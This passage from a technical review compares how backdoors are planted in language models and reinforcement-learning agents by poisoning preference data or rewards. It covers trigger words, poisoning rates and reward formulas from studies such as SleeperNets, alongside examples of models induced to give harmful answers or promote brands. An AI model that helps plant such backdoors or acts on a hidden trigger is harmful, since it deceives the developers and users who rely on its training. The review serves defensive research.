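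Rando and Tramèr state in a footnote that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but they report no experiment to support this. The statement is plausible because the models had not yet gone through PPO for harmlessness and probably complied with some harmful requests even without demonstrations. They also don't give the poisoning rate at which the attack works under those conditions. The 5% threshold comes from the runs with demonstrations and could be higher without them. Finding out would require a run with clean SFT data and a measurement of how often the model complies with harmful requests before PPO.

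*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO runs that started from publicly available SFT models, so the poisoned data entered only at the preference stage. The target behavior was to express a negative opinion of AI whenever a prompt was about it. Even with 10% of the pairs poisoned, success rates were limited, and the models learned to rank the poisoned responses higher without reliably producing them. This result cannot provide a threshold for PPO, because both the training method and the target behavior differ from those in the Llama 2 experiments. It does show that this gap between ranking and producing responses can occur even when training involves no rollouts.

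### How far the result carries

The preference data came from Anthropic's models, not the Llama 2 models under attack, so the attacker could not write prompts suited to the target model. The reward models also learned from responses that may have looked quite different from those they later scored during PPO. Rando and Tramèr warn that the attack might behave differently in a pipeline that collects fresh comparisons during training. These could help an attacker who keeps mislabeling the model's latest responses, or help honest annotators correct the model.

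The experiments also assumed that nobody checks the labels. A developer who had a second person judge some of the comparisons might notice that one annotator repeatedly prefers harmful responses. The harmful prompts would not stand out, because annotators write such prompts to teach the model to refuse.

The training process was also fragile. Rando and Tramèr had to add examples of broken text to the reward model's training data as rejected responses, and some models still produced very short or endlessly repetitive answers. A model that gives nearly the same refusal to every request also explores few alternatives. Better data and a more stable pipeline could therefore make the backdoor easier or harder to install.

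The same method works reliably when the attacker controls much more of the data. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) used it to put a different backdoor into each of five 7B Llama 2 models for a competition in which teams searched for the hidden triggers. They poisoned 25% of the data to make sure the backdoors were strong. The models' average scores from a clean reward model, where higher means safer, ranged from 1.9 to 3.3 without the trigger and from −5.1 to −12.1 with it. Random strings also lowered the scores, in one model from 2.8 to −0.5, so the harmful behavior was not perfectly specific to the trigger.

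In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later replication at low poisoning rates. They trained two smaller models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, with PPO on the same Anthropic data. They attached the trigger only to violent requests, and a language model judged whether each response was harmful. With Rando and Tramèr's trigger word, both models gave harmful responses to about 62% of triggered requests at a 1% poisoning rate and about 70% at 10%.

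The trigger explains only part of these numbers, which seem to put the threshold well below 5%. Dutta and colleagues give no results for unpoisoned models and no separate rate for violent requests without a trigger. In the closest substitute for these baselines, they replaced the trigger word after the request with an angry sentence unfamiliar to these models. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the models responded harmfully to 42% and 44% of those requests. The trigger word thus added about 20 percentage points at 1% poisoning and 21 to 24 at 10%.

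So the experiment does indicate a partial backdoor at 1%. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because an increase of that size might not have shown up in Rando and Tramèr's greedy responses. Restricting the poison to violent requests also makes the attack more like their single-topic run than their universal one. The SFT stage again contained poisoned examples, so the repetition doesn't show what reward alone could have done.

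Dutta and colleagues ran the same attack with DPO, which tests more directly whether the attacker's control over responses matters. At a poisoning rate of 1%, Gemma-2B trained with DPO gave harmful responses to 67.5% of triggered requests and Llama-3.2-3B to 66%, four or five percentage points more than with PPO. At 10%, DPO was about ten points ahead in the Llama model and two points behind in Gemma. Dutta and colleagues conclude that DPO is more vulnerable, but the difference is small for a method that trains directly on the attacker's preferred text. The poisoned SFT examples may have narrowed it by giving PPO harmful responses to reinforce from the start.

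## Other attacks on preference training and where the behavior came from

The Llama 2 experiments, which found a threshold of about 5%, could not separate the effect of reward from the effect of the poisoned examples in the SFT stage. Other attacks on preference training differ in whether the language model saw such examples and in how often it already produced the target behavior, so comparing them gives some idea of what reward can do by itself. Most of these attacks date from 2023 and 2024 and used models much weaker than current ones, so their success rates are only of historical interest, but the comparison is still useful.

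### Behaviors the model already produced

The earliest attack, described in *BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023), had a very easy target. GPT-2, an early language model with 1.5 billion parameters, had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers trained a reward model on review data at a poisoning rate of 10%, so that it gave high scores to wrong answers when the prompt contained the trigger. Reinforcement learning against this reward model then gave GPT-2 the backdoor, with an attack success rate of 98.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.6%, compared with 93.8% after training without the attack.

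Shi and colleagues describe no triggered examples for the language model, so reward alone seems to have installed this backdoor. But the wrong answer was never rare. In the published examples, GPT-2 answers with one of two words. It was wrong on about 6% of reviews even after clean training, and probably more often before training. A one-word answer also makes credit assignment easy. The attacker had more power than an annotator, since the victim uses the attacker's reward model and training algorithm.

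In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker much less control, letting it flip preference labels but not edit any prompt or response. The trigger was a common word that already began many of the questions, and the target behavior was a longer answer. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 52,000 clean instruction examples, flipped 5% of the labels in a large set of safety comparisons, trained a reward model on the result, and ran PPO. They chose which labels to flip with a method called RankPoison, which picks pairs in which the rejected response is much longer than the preferred one but a clean reward model scores the two about equally.

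| Labels | Reward model favors longer response, with trigger | Same, without trigger | Average answer length in tokens, with trigger | Same, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 32.9% | 43.6% | 65.3 | 62.3 |
| 5% flipped, random choice | 58.6% | 44.0% | 67.1 | 61.3 |
| 5% flipped, RankPoison | 64.8% | 44.3% | 80.8 | 71.1 |

RankPoison is a clearer case of a reward-only backdoor than the Llama 2 attack, because no demonstration of the backdoor reached the language model. Exploration was not an obstacle, since any model's answers vary in length and PPO could compare longer and shorter ones from the start. Even so, the random label flips failed. They raised the share of triggered pairs in which the reward model favored the longer response from 33% to 59%, but triggered answers grew by less than two tokens. This is likely because a reward that favors length in only 59% of pairs gives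 a weak and inconsistent incentive to write longer answers.

RankPoison lengthened answers by 15.5 tokens with the trigger and by 8.8 tokens without it, so only about 7 tokens of the increase depended on the trigger. The spread to ordinary answers must have happened during PPO, because the reward model's treatment of length on ordinary questions hardly changed. This resembles the two-parameter sketch earlier in the report, in which a behavior rewarded only under the trigger rises half as fast on ordinary prompts as on triggered ones if nothing penalizes it there.

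Wang and colleagues also tried a rarer behavior, this time without a trigger. They flipped 5% of the labels toward responses with more exclamation marks, and the frequency of exclamation marks in the trained model's responses rose to 76.3%, compared with 1.7% for a model trained on clean labels. So label poisoning can make a fairly rare behavior common without giving the language model any examples to copy. However, an exclamation mark is a single character that fits at the end of almost any sentence, and the model did not have to learn when to use it.

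### Examples first, then reward

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested an attack meant to make a model mention a particular entity, such as a company, in a positive or negative tone, whatever the question. Models rarely do this unprompted, and the attack has no trigger. They tested six entities, both tones and two preference datasets, for 24 cases in total. For each case they had another language model, PaLM 2, rewrite preferred replies to include the entity, and added pairs containing the rewritten replies to the preference data. The added pairs amounted to 1% of the larger dataset and 4.6% of the smaller one.

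The rewritten replies also made up 5.1% and 2.3% of the SFT examples. The language model, an 11-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5, had therefore copied the target behavior before reward training began.

For the reward stage, Baumgärtner and colleagues used best-of-N sampling instead of PPO. In each of three rounds, the language model wrote 32 replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the language model trained on the top-scoring reply. This method depends on exploration because the reward model can only select from replies that the language model has written. In *PoisonBench*, models trained on clean data mentioned Starbucks in at most 3 of 8,552 test answers. At that rate, a set of 32 replies would contain a mention about 1% of the time.

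With the planted examples, 18 of the 24 cases succeeded, meaning that mentions of the entity in the intended tone increased and reached at least 10%. The table shows a selection. Each figure is the share of test prompts whose top-ranked reply mentioned the entity in that tone.

| Dataset, entity and tone | After SFT | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, Pfizer, positive | 29.8% | 96.1% | 99.5% |
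| Smaller, Coca-Cola, positive | 7.9% | 55.5% | 99.9% |
| Smaller, refugees, positive | 3.1% | 20.2% | 99.7% |
| Smaller, Coca-Cola, negative | 0.8% | 1.1% | 11.2% |
| Smaller, Pfizer, negative | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Larger, Shell, negative | 5.3% | 6.6% | 3.0% |

The attack succeeded in every case where more than 5.3% of replies mentioned the entity at the start. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a clean language model that already mentions the entity more often than that. This requirement is too strict, because six of the twelve cases at or below 5.3% also succeeded, including one that started at 0.8%. The 5.3% figure also combines how often the language model mentioned the entity with how strongly the reward model favored the mention, because it was measured on replies the reward model had already ranked highest.

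Some of the attacks seem to have failed because the reward model gave too little incentive. Three of the six ended with fewer mentions of the entity than they started with. Since each round trains only on the top-scoring replies, a decline suggests that the reward model did not favor replies containing the entity. The poisoned reward models also favored negative mentions less reliably than positive ones. On the smaller dataset, they scored the planted reply above the original preferred one in 95% of pairs for positive mentions and 80% for negative ones.

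Without the poisoned reward, the planted examples were not enough to make the behavior common. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned language model's replies, the chosen reply seldom mentioned the entity unless most of the candidates did. In this attack, the poisoned reward amplified a behavior that the examples had introduced. No run tested poisoned rewards with a clean SFT stage.

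### Training on fixed pairs

DPO trains on existing responses, so it needs no exploration. If exploration accounts for much of the difficulty of installing a backdoor through reward signals, DPO should be easier to poison than PPO.

Pathmanathan and colleagues report that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough for DPO, while PPO requires at least 4%. But they ran no PPO experiments, and they compared their own selective attack on DPO with Rando and Tramèr's random poisoning of PPO.

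Even the 0.5% figure depends on the measure. After Llama 2 was trained for five epochs, GPT-4 rated its triggered responses as more harmful with 0.5% selected pairs (3.42 on a five-point scale) than with 5% random pairs (2.93). But when a clean reward model scored the responses, the trigger had a larger effect with the random pairs, lowering scores by about 4.3 points, compared with about 2.5 for the selected pairs.

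Under the exploration account, DPO should have a large advantage over PPO only when the model almost never shows the target behavior. The Llama 2 models probably complied with some harmful requests before the attack, so supplying harmful text helped the attacker little. The similar thresholds for DPO and PPO under random poisoning therefore don't refute the account.

*PoisonBench* tests targets of this kind, but only with preference methods that train on fixed pairs. The attacker wants triggered responses to mention a particular entity. Another language model wrote the entity into the preferred responses in 3% of the pairs, and the SFT stage was clean. Qwen-1.5-14b mentioned Starbucks in 97.5% of triggered answers after poisoned DPO, compared with none of 8,552 test answers after clean training.

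Reward alone would probably have failed on the Starbucks target. None of 8,552 answers mentioned Starbucks, so the base rate is below about 0.035%, at 95% confidence. With eight rollouts for each of the roughly 4,800 poisoned prompts, a learner could expect at most about 14 mentions in one pass. In the puzzle games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a model needed about 35 groups with a success to have a 50% chance of learning. Nobody has run PPO on the Starbucks target, so this prediction is untested.

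An entity's base rate also did little to predict whether DPO could plant it. Clean models mentioned Trump in 18 to 38 of the 8,552 answers and Starbucks in at most three, but the attack raised mentions of Starbucks by 34 percentage points and mentions of Trump by 31, averaged over the benchmark's 22 models. One would expect this of a method that doesn't depend on the model's own attempts.

DPO is still harder to poison than SFT. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, *PoisonBench* reports an average success of 3.6 points when the preference stage is poisoned and 86.4 points when the SFT stage is. For Llama-3-8b, the figures are 42.5 and 95.3. Both stages gave the model text to learn from, so exploration cannot explain the difference. One possible reason is that DPO can satisfy its objective by making the rejected response less likely, without making the attacker's response common. This is consistent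 with the 2026 BenchDoor experiments, in which models learned to rank poisoned responses higher without reliably producing them.

### A prompt that supplies the answer

An attacker who cannot write training responses may still be able to influence what the model says. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an ordinary chatbot user who writes prompts and rates the replies. The user's prompt contains one true statement and one false one, and asks the model to pick one at random. The user rates the reply as good whenever the model gives the false statement. The false statement appeared in 43% of replies from GPT-5, 47% from the open model Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% from Zephyr-7B, also an open model.

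Hillel and colleagues aimed for rates like these, with a prompt that produces the false answer often but not always, because a reply that is already certain leaves nothing to reinforce. In the simple model of training earlier in the report, learning also stops when a reply is certain, because its speed is proportional to p(1 − p). That speed is greatest at a base rate of 50%, where it is about 250 times as large as at 0.1%.

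Because the prompt spells out the wanted answer, the reply counts as a demonstration even though the model writes it. Hillel and colleagues also mainly used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) rather than PPO. KTO learns from a fixed set of responses marked good or bad, so the model makes no further attempts once training starts.

In one experiment, Zephyr-7B was trained on 2,000 rated responses, 10% of them poisoned, and then asked multiple-choice questions about invented creatures. The model chose the false claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had also put the question into the prompt. Inserting the false answers directly into the training data raised the rate to 97%. With DPO, the effect was much smaller, at about 11%.

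Attacks on factual claims had weaker results with open questions. The direct insertions still worked, at 93%, but the user's feedback had no visible effect until the researchers used 5,000 poisoned responses in a set of 10,000, which led to false claims in 16% of answers. Insecure code was much easier to induce. With only 200 poisoned responses, 60% of the model's solutions contained a particular security flaw, though Hillel and colleagues don't report how often the clean model wrote the insecure version, so the size of the increase is unknown. They suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than replacing what it knows with a new claim.

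None of these effects is tied to a trigger. The tests leave out the attacker's prompt, and the attack succeeds only if the false answer carries over to ordinary questions. The attack shows how a rare answer can become available for reinforcement, but not how a model could learn to give that answer only for one kind of input.

The amount of clean data mattered less than in Rando and Tramèr's Llama 2 experiments, where the poisoning rate was more important than the number of poisoned prompts. On multiple-choice questions about false financial news, 100 poisoned responses among 10,000 clean ones still gave a success rate of 73%, compared with 34% with no poison. The difference may come from the content of the clean data. In the Llama 2 runs, it trained the model to refuse, which directly opposes the target behavior, while ordinary feedback on unrelated topics does little to correct a false claim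 about the stock market.

### Exploration and the rival explanations

The results fit the exploration account fairly well. The attacks that worked without demonstrations rewarded a wrong one-word answer, a longer answer or an exclamation mark, all of which the model already produced. Attacks that targeted much rarer content, such as a brand name in an unrelated answer or a fact about an invented creature, supplied that content in training examples or in the prompt. Later PPO work has not tested the harder case, in which reward alone must install a rare behavior. Dutta and colleagues obtained a partial backdoor at a 1% poisoning rate in 2025, but their SFT stage contained poisoned examples.

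The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose these combinations. The group includes no failed attempt to train brand promotion through reward alone. Common behaviors also tend to be simple. A wrong one-word answer is both frequent and easy to learn, so BadGPT could have succeeded as much because the task was easy as because the base rate was high. Separating the two explanations would require runs that vary only the base rate and keep the target behavior, trigger and reward the same.

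The trigger can matter as much as the behavior. In *PoisonBench*, a short question that fits naturally after almost any prompt raised mentions of Tesla by only 5.6 percentage points in Llama-3-8b. With the same share of poisoned data, an unusual word in the same position raised them by 96.6 points. *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) also used DPO, poisoning 1% to 5% of about 75,000 pairs to make models respond harmfully. A fixed sentence worked well as a trigger, as did paraphrases optimized for another language model to recognize, but switching to an informal style worked poorly. A lack of exploration can't explain these failures, because DPO involves no exploration. The model probably did not learn to tell triggered prompts from ordinary ones. An attack through rewards could fail for the same reason, even if the model often produced the target behavior. RankPoison's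 trigger was an ordinary question word, which may be part of why its effect spread to other questions.

Model size explains much less. In the Qwen-2.5 family, average success in *PoisonBench* rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In Llama 2, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion. Yi-1.5-9b barely responded to the attack, and its mentions of the entity rose by less than 10 points in the two cases tested with up to five epochs of training. Because results varied this much between models of similar size under a method that needs no exploration, one failed attack on one model is poor evidence about exploration.

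## Atari agents: choosing freely versus being forced to act

None of the language-model studies compared the same attack with and without demonstrations while keeping everything else equal. Kiourti and colleagues came close in 2019, using agents that play Atari games. Their attack, TrojDRL, has two versions with the same kind of trigger and the same altered rewards, and both installed the backdoor. In one, the attacker dictates the agent's move whenever the trigger is on the screen. In the other, the agent picks every move itself.

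### The strong and the weak attacker

The strong attacker is a company that trains the agent for a client and controls everything that passes between the agent and the game. The weak attacker has built or tampered with the game, but the client trains the agent, so the attacker cannot change the agent's moves. Neither attacker can change the learning algorithm or the design of the network.

Both attackers stamp the trigger on the screen at regular intervals. The strong attacker then overrides the agent's move, alternating between the target action and some other action so that each is taken in half of the triggered states. The weak attacker lets the agent choose its own move. Both attackers set the reward to +1 for the target action and −1 for any other action, the two ends of the games' normal reward range. One line of the published pseudocode would skip the penalty, but the text and the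 separate reward function both include it.

The strong attacker forces both target and non-target actions because the advantage depends on a difference in reward. If the agent only ever took the target action under the trigger, its value estimate would rise to match that action's reward, and there would be no lower reward to compare it with.

If only the immediate reward counts, an action's advantage is its reward minus the average reward. With forced moves, half of the rewards are +1 and half are −1, so the average is 0. The target action then has an advantage of +1, and any other action has an advantage of −1. When the agent chooses freely and takes the target action with probability p, the average reward is 2p − 1, so the advantages are 2(1 − p) for the target action and −2p for any other action. With four equally likely actions, the advantages are +1.5 and −0.5.

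Learning could begin without the penalty, because the target action would still have an advantage of 0.75 at p = 0.25 if other actions earned 0. The penalty doubles this advantage, which helps because the target action can also make the agent lose points later, for instance by letting the ball past the paddle.

Kiourti and colleagues also tried an untargeted attack, in which the attacker forces a random action in each triggered state and always rewards it with +1. Because there is no reward gap between actions, the trained agent spreads its choices over many of them when the trigger appears. This ruins the agent's play but gives the attacker no control over what it does. The untargeted attack also needed more triggered states, 80,000 in Crazy Climber.

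### Results on six games

For the targeted attacks, adding the trigger to 20,000 of 80 million game states was enough, a poisoning rate of 0.025%. Across the games, the backdoored agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present, and they played as well as clean agents without it.

Kiourti and colleagues report separate results for the two attackers on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They counted how many states passed before the agent lost a life, first with the trigger in every state and then without it.

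| Breakout agent | Mean states until a life is lost, with trigger | Same, without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacker | 24 | 660 |
| Weak attacker | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted attack | 20 | 741 |
| Clean | 723 | 613 |

The difference between 24 and 26 is negligible, since both have a standard deviation of 12. The differences in the right-hand column are also well within the noise.

So the agent didn't need forced actions to learn this backdoor. But this doesn't show that free choice was equally efficient, because both attacks scored close to the limit of these measures. The ball takes about 20 states to travel between paddle hits, so both agents were losing it almost as soon as they could. Success rates of 99% to 100% also leave little room for a difference. If forcing actions speeds up learning, the effect would appear at a lower poisoning rate or partway through training.

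### Why free choice was enough

Breakout has only four actions, and Crazy Climber has about nine. An untrained agent chooses roughly at random, so in Breakout it takes the target action in about a quarter of triggered states. 20,000 triggered states would therefore contain about 5,000 rewarded examples of the behavior, far more than the 35 or so successful groups that models typically needed in the puzzle experiments. Kiourti and colleagues found that a clean agent almost always spreads its choices over several actions, so its behavior doesn't become fixed later either.

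Credit assignment was also easy because the altered reward arrives on the same step as the action. The agent still needed some training to recognize the trigger, since it needed more triggered states when the patch of pixels was smaller.

A rough calculation shows that forcing would matter more when the agent rarely chooses the target action at the start. In the simple model of training used earlier, each triggered state changes the score z, which sets the probability p of the target action. With free choice and rewards of +1 and −1, the average change in z is proportional to 2p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is small. With forced moves, half of the updates contribute 1 − p and the other half contribute p, so the average is 0.5 whatever p is.

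| Probability of the target action | Push with free choice | Push with forced moves | Gain from forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (four actions) | 0.375 | 0.5 | 1.3 times |
| 11% (nine actions) | 0.20 | 0.5 | 2.5 times |
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.5 | 25 times |
| 0.2% | 0.004 | 0.5 | 125 times |

The calculation ignores later rewards and assumes plain policy-gradient updates. It suggests that forcing the target action makes little difference when the agent has only four actions, but a large difference when the target behavior is as rare as those attackers often want from a language model. TrojDRL's weak-attacker result therefore shows that reward alone can install a backdoor, but only in a setting where the agent could easily find the target action by exploring.

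### Fewer triggers, chosen more carefully

*BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) cuts the poisoning rate to about a tenth of TrojDRL's. The attacker adds the trigger only to states where the target action would reduce the agent's future reward the most. The attacker estimates these reductions beforehand on a simulator, and also tunes the trigger so that learning the backdoor changes the network in much the same direction as learning the game. In the main version, the attacker forces the agent's actions, as TrojDRL's strong attacker does.

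At poisoning rates of 0.002% to 0.003%, BadRL reached a 100% attack success rate in all four Atari games tested. TrojDRL, which worked well at 0.025%, still reached 99% in Pong at these lower rates, but only 35% in Qbert, 27% in Breakout and 16% in Space Invaders. The Breakout result is about the 25% expected from choosing among four actions at random.

Cui and colleagues also ran a weak version of the attack that lets the agent choose its own actions. They report that it had a lower success rate, and that the versions with forced actions remained more effective as the poisoning rate fell. They give no figures for the difference in the published paper. Its direction matches the calculation above, since an attacker with few triggered states can't waste most of them on the wrong action.

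BadRL's choice of states may add to the problem. A competent agent seldom makes a disastrous move at a critical moment, so it probably takes the target action least often in the states BadRL selects. An attacker who can force the action doesn't depend on how often the agent would choose it.

Timing involves a similar trade-off. *TooBadRL* found that when the attack began at the start of training, its success rate rose quickly but the agent never learned its normal task properly. In Hopper, a one-legged robot task, normal performance stayed near zero. The paper's attacker therefore waits until normal performance has leveled off before adding triggers. By then an agent usually tries fewer actions, so a reward-only attacker who waited would probably see the target action less often. *TooBadRL*'s attacker periodically forces the target action, and the paper reports no run without forcing.

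TooBadRL also raises the base rate by choosing the trigger carefully. Its trigger is a single number in the agent's observation, such as a joint angle. The attacker picks the number that most influences the agent's choices, then searches for the value at which the current agent is most likely to take the target action. This can make the target action more common under the trigger before any rewards change. A reward-only attacker who knew enough about the agent could do the same without demonstrations.

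On four tasks, TooBadRL's combined score for attack success and normal performance was between 0.97 and 1.00 with an optimized trigger value and between 0.16 and 0.29 with a random one. Exploration alone can't explain the gap, because the attacker forced actions in both cases. A random value may look like an ordinary observation, which would leave the agent unable to tell when the trigger is present. An optimized value may also push even a clean agent toward the target action, and TooBadRL's success rates don't subtract that effect.

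### Removing the forced actions

The most informative ablation is in *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The attack forces the target action at a fixed frequency and adjusts the size of the altered reward during training, based on how well the agent is learning both its normal task and the backdoor. The researchers removed one component of the attack at a time and measured its success rate on three sets of tasks.

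| Tasks | Kind of actions | Full attack | Without forced actions | Without reward adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, six control tasks | Four tasks with a short list of actions, two with continuous ones | 85.5% | 84.3% | 40.2% |
| PyBullet, three simulated robots | Continuous | 88.8% | 42.1% | 1.1% |
| MPE, two games with several agents | Continuous | 53.3% | 9.5% | 2.9% |

On the Gym tasks, most of which offer a short list of actions, forcing the agent's actions made almost no difference, which agrees with TrojDRL's result on Atari. On the simulated robots, where an action is a set of motor commands that can each take any value in a range, removing the forced actions cut the success rate by more than half. Ma and colleagues attribute such failures to the agent rarely taking the target action.

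An agent that chooses freely may rarely take the target action. Ma and colleagues count an action as a hit only if it lies within a distance of 0.05 of the target. Suppose each motor command ranges from −1 to 1 and the agent chooses uniformly at random. With a single command, it hits a target in the middle of the range 5% of the time. With three commands the chance is about 1 in 15,000, and with six it is about 1 in 800 million. Real agents don't choose uniformly, and if the simulator cuts off commands that exceed the limit, a target at the end of the range can come up much more often. That may be partly why the attack still succeeded 42% of the time without forcing.

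The robot tasks are better evidence that forced actions matter than the multi-agent games are. In those games, the attack also collapsed when Ma and colleagues removed other parts of it, such as the delay before the first trigger, so it was fragile in general. On the robots, the success rate was still 91% without the delay, so forced actions mattered more there than the delay did. The result is still an average over three tasks, so the attack may have nearly always succeeded on one robot and failed on another.

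### Continuous actions without demonstrations

Attacks on agents with continuous actions can succeed under free exploration, and forcing the agent's actions doesn't always make them work. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) retested TrojDRL, including its forced actions. Its success rates were between 88% and 99% on four Atari games at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, but only 20%, 26% and 66% on three simulated robots at 1%. The robot results were this low even though the altered reward had been adapted to depend on the distance from the target, so the agent could receive a useful signal without hitting the target exactly.

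Exploration alone therefore seems unlikely to explain these failures. Ma and colleagues also got a very different result when they used TrojDRL's +1 and −1 rewards in their own experiments. The agents took the target action in 95% to 99.5% of triggered states on three similar robots, although normal performance dropped sharply on two. The outcome evidently depends a good deal on how researchers adapt an attack designed for Atari.

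Rathbun and colleagues also built Daze, an attack that works without forcing target actions or altering rewards. The attacker supplies the agent's training simulator. If the agent ignores the target action when the trigger appears, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones, which usually lowers its ordinary reward. The further the agent's action is from the target, the more of its actions are replaced. Daze succeeded 92% to 98.5% of the time on the same three robots, at the same 1% poisoning rate.

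Daze isn't a reward-only attack, because it changes what the agent's actions do. But it supplies no demonstration, so the agents must have found the target action through their own exploration. The graded penalty probably helped, because an agent does better by moving even part of the way toward the target. Ma and colleagues' reward doesn't provide this guidance, since an action just outside the permitted distance gets the same penalty as one far away. A rare target action is a much smaller obstacle when actions close to it also get some reward, as in the experiments where language models learned new reasoning steps through easier problems.

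Forcing the action can't make up for a poor incentive either. When Ma and colleagues kept the forcing but stopped adjusting the reward, the success rate fell to 40% on the Gym tasks and to 3% or less on the other two sets. The agents were still made to take the target action under the trigger, but the reward for it was the wrong size. Kiourti and colleagues had used one fixed pair of rewards for all their games. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* later tested TrojDRL on harder tasks and with limits on the altered rewards.

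## How large the reward must be: SleeperNets and Q-Incept

An agent can take the target action under the trigger thousands of times and still learn to avoid it if the action reduces its later rewards by more than the attacker adds for taking it. This may be why Ma and colleagues installed so few backdoors on simulated robots when they forced the target action but stopped adjusting the reward.

### When the bonus is smaller than the loss

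*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* uses a game with a single decision to illustrate the problem. The ordinary action earns nothing at first and then 1 point at every later step, forever. The target action ends the game with no points. All rewards in the game lie between 0 and 1.

Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so a point earned t steps from now counts as γᵗ points today. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the ordinary action is worth 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 99. Suppose the attacker shows the trigger at the decision and can set the immediate reward anywhere in the normal range. The attacker's best option is to give a reward of 1 for the target action and 0 for the ordinary one. The target action is then worth 1 and the ordinary action is still worth 99, so an agent that learns well will still choose the ordinary action.

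The same reasoning gives a general condition. If altered rewards must stay between L and U, the target action can be the best choice only if

U − L > γ · (V_other − V_target)

V_other and V_target are the values of the situations that the two actions lead to, so the right-hand side is the future reward that the agent gives up by taking the target action. In the example, the range of rewards is 1 and the agent gives up 99.

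An attacker with no cap on rewards can use larger ones. If the attacker gives a fixed reward of +c for the target action and −c for the ordinary one, the target action is worth c and the ordinary action is worth 99 − c, so c must exceed 49.5. At a discount factor of 0.999, c must exceed 499.5. TrojDRL's rewards of +1 and −1 can offset a loss of at most 2, which was apparently enough in the Atari games where it worked.

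The condition matters only when later rewards can follow the rewarded action. When a language model's whole response gets one score, there are no later rewards, so the target response only has to score higher than the alternatives.

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that for any fixed c there are tasks in which c is too small, so raising c is not a general solution. A large c can also spoil the agent's normal behavior, because the agent learns that encountering the trigger leads to reward. In the paper's example, the agent can take a short or a long path to a goal worth c, and the long path has one more state in which the trigger might appear. At a discount factor of 0.99, the long path becomes the better choice once the trigger appears in more than 1% of states.

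### Cancelling the later consequences

The SleeperNets attack adapts the reward to each situation. The attacker lets the agent finish an episode, picks some of the recorded steps at random, and adds the trigger to what the agent observed there. The recorded actions stay as the agent chose them. Before the agent learns from the record, the attacker replaces the reward at each triggered step with

b − γ · V(next state)

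Here b is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 if it didn't. The attacker estimates V, the value of the next state, from the rewards in the rest of the episode. Subtracting this term cancels the value of the later rewards, so the step's total value is exactly b. In the example, the ordinary action now gets an immediate reward of −99 followed by rewards totaling 99, so its total value is 0, while the target action's is 1.

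The decision is worth 99 to the agent without the trigger but at most 1 with it, so the agent's action just before the trigger appeared would look about 97 points worse than it was. To protect normal behavior, the attacker also adds this difference to the reward for that action.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that, under the altered rewards, a policy is optimal in triggered states exactly when it always takes the target action, and optimal in ordinary states exactly when it is also optimal in the unaltered task. The proofs assume that triggered observations never occur in normal play, that each corresponds to exactly one ordinary observation, and that the attacker knows the value of every state under the agent's current policy. They also put no limit on the size of the rewards.

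These guarantees remove the incentive obstacle but not the exploration obstacle, because they don't show that a learner will reach the best policy.

In the experiments, the agents chose all their own actions, and the attacker could alter at most 0.5% of the steps. The table compares SleeperNets with TrojDRL's weak attacker, which also lets the agent choose its actions but uses fixed rewards. Each figure averages three training runs with the best reward setting. The last column gives the TrojDRL agent's score without the trigger as a share of a clean agent's score.

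| Task | SleeperNets, attack success | TrojDRL, attack success | TrojDRL, normal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge (driving) | 100% | 57.2% | 91.4% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 100% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Q*bert (Atari) | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Breakout (Atari) | 100% | 99.8% | 97.7% |

SleeperNets agents kept at least 96.5% of the normal score on every task.

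The clearest evidence that the reward was the obstacle comes from Car Racing. Rathbun and colleagues varied how much of the later consequences the attack cancelled, while keeping the bonus at 10 and the share of triggered steps fixed. The success rate was 22% with no cancellation, 74% with half cancellation, though the runs differed widely, and 100% with full cancellation. TrojDRL could partly make up for the missing cancellation with a larger fixed reward. Doubling its reward from 5 to 10 raised its success rate from 18% to 73%, but also cut the agent's normal score from 96% to 27% of a clean agent's.

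In Breakout, Safety Car and Bitcoin trading, by contrast, SleeperNets succeeded almost every time without cancellation. Taking the target action probably reduces the agent's task reward only slightly in these tasks. Rathbun and colleagues note, for instance, that the trading agent can reverse a bad position the next day.

The Highway Merge results also show that training can fall short of the optimal policy. When the attacker cancels all later consequences, any positive bonus makes the target action optimal, yet a bonus of 5 gave a success rate of only 34%, while a bonus of 10 gave 99%. The simple model of training earlier in the report predicts a longer delay for a smaller bonus, because the waiting time is inversely proportional to the reward gap.

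### Rewards limited to the normal range

SleeperNets can require arbitrarily large changes to rewards, which its inventors name as its main limitation. Many training programs clip rewards to a narrow range or rescale them, and clipping would turn the −99 in the example into 0. In Q*bert, where normal rewards run from 0 to 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL changed rewards to values as low as −5 and as high as +6.

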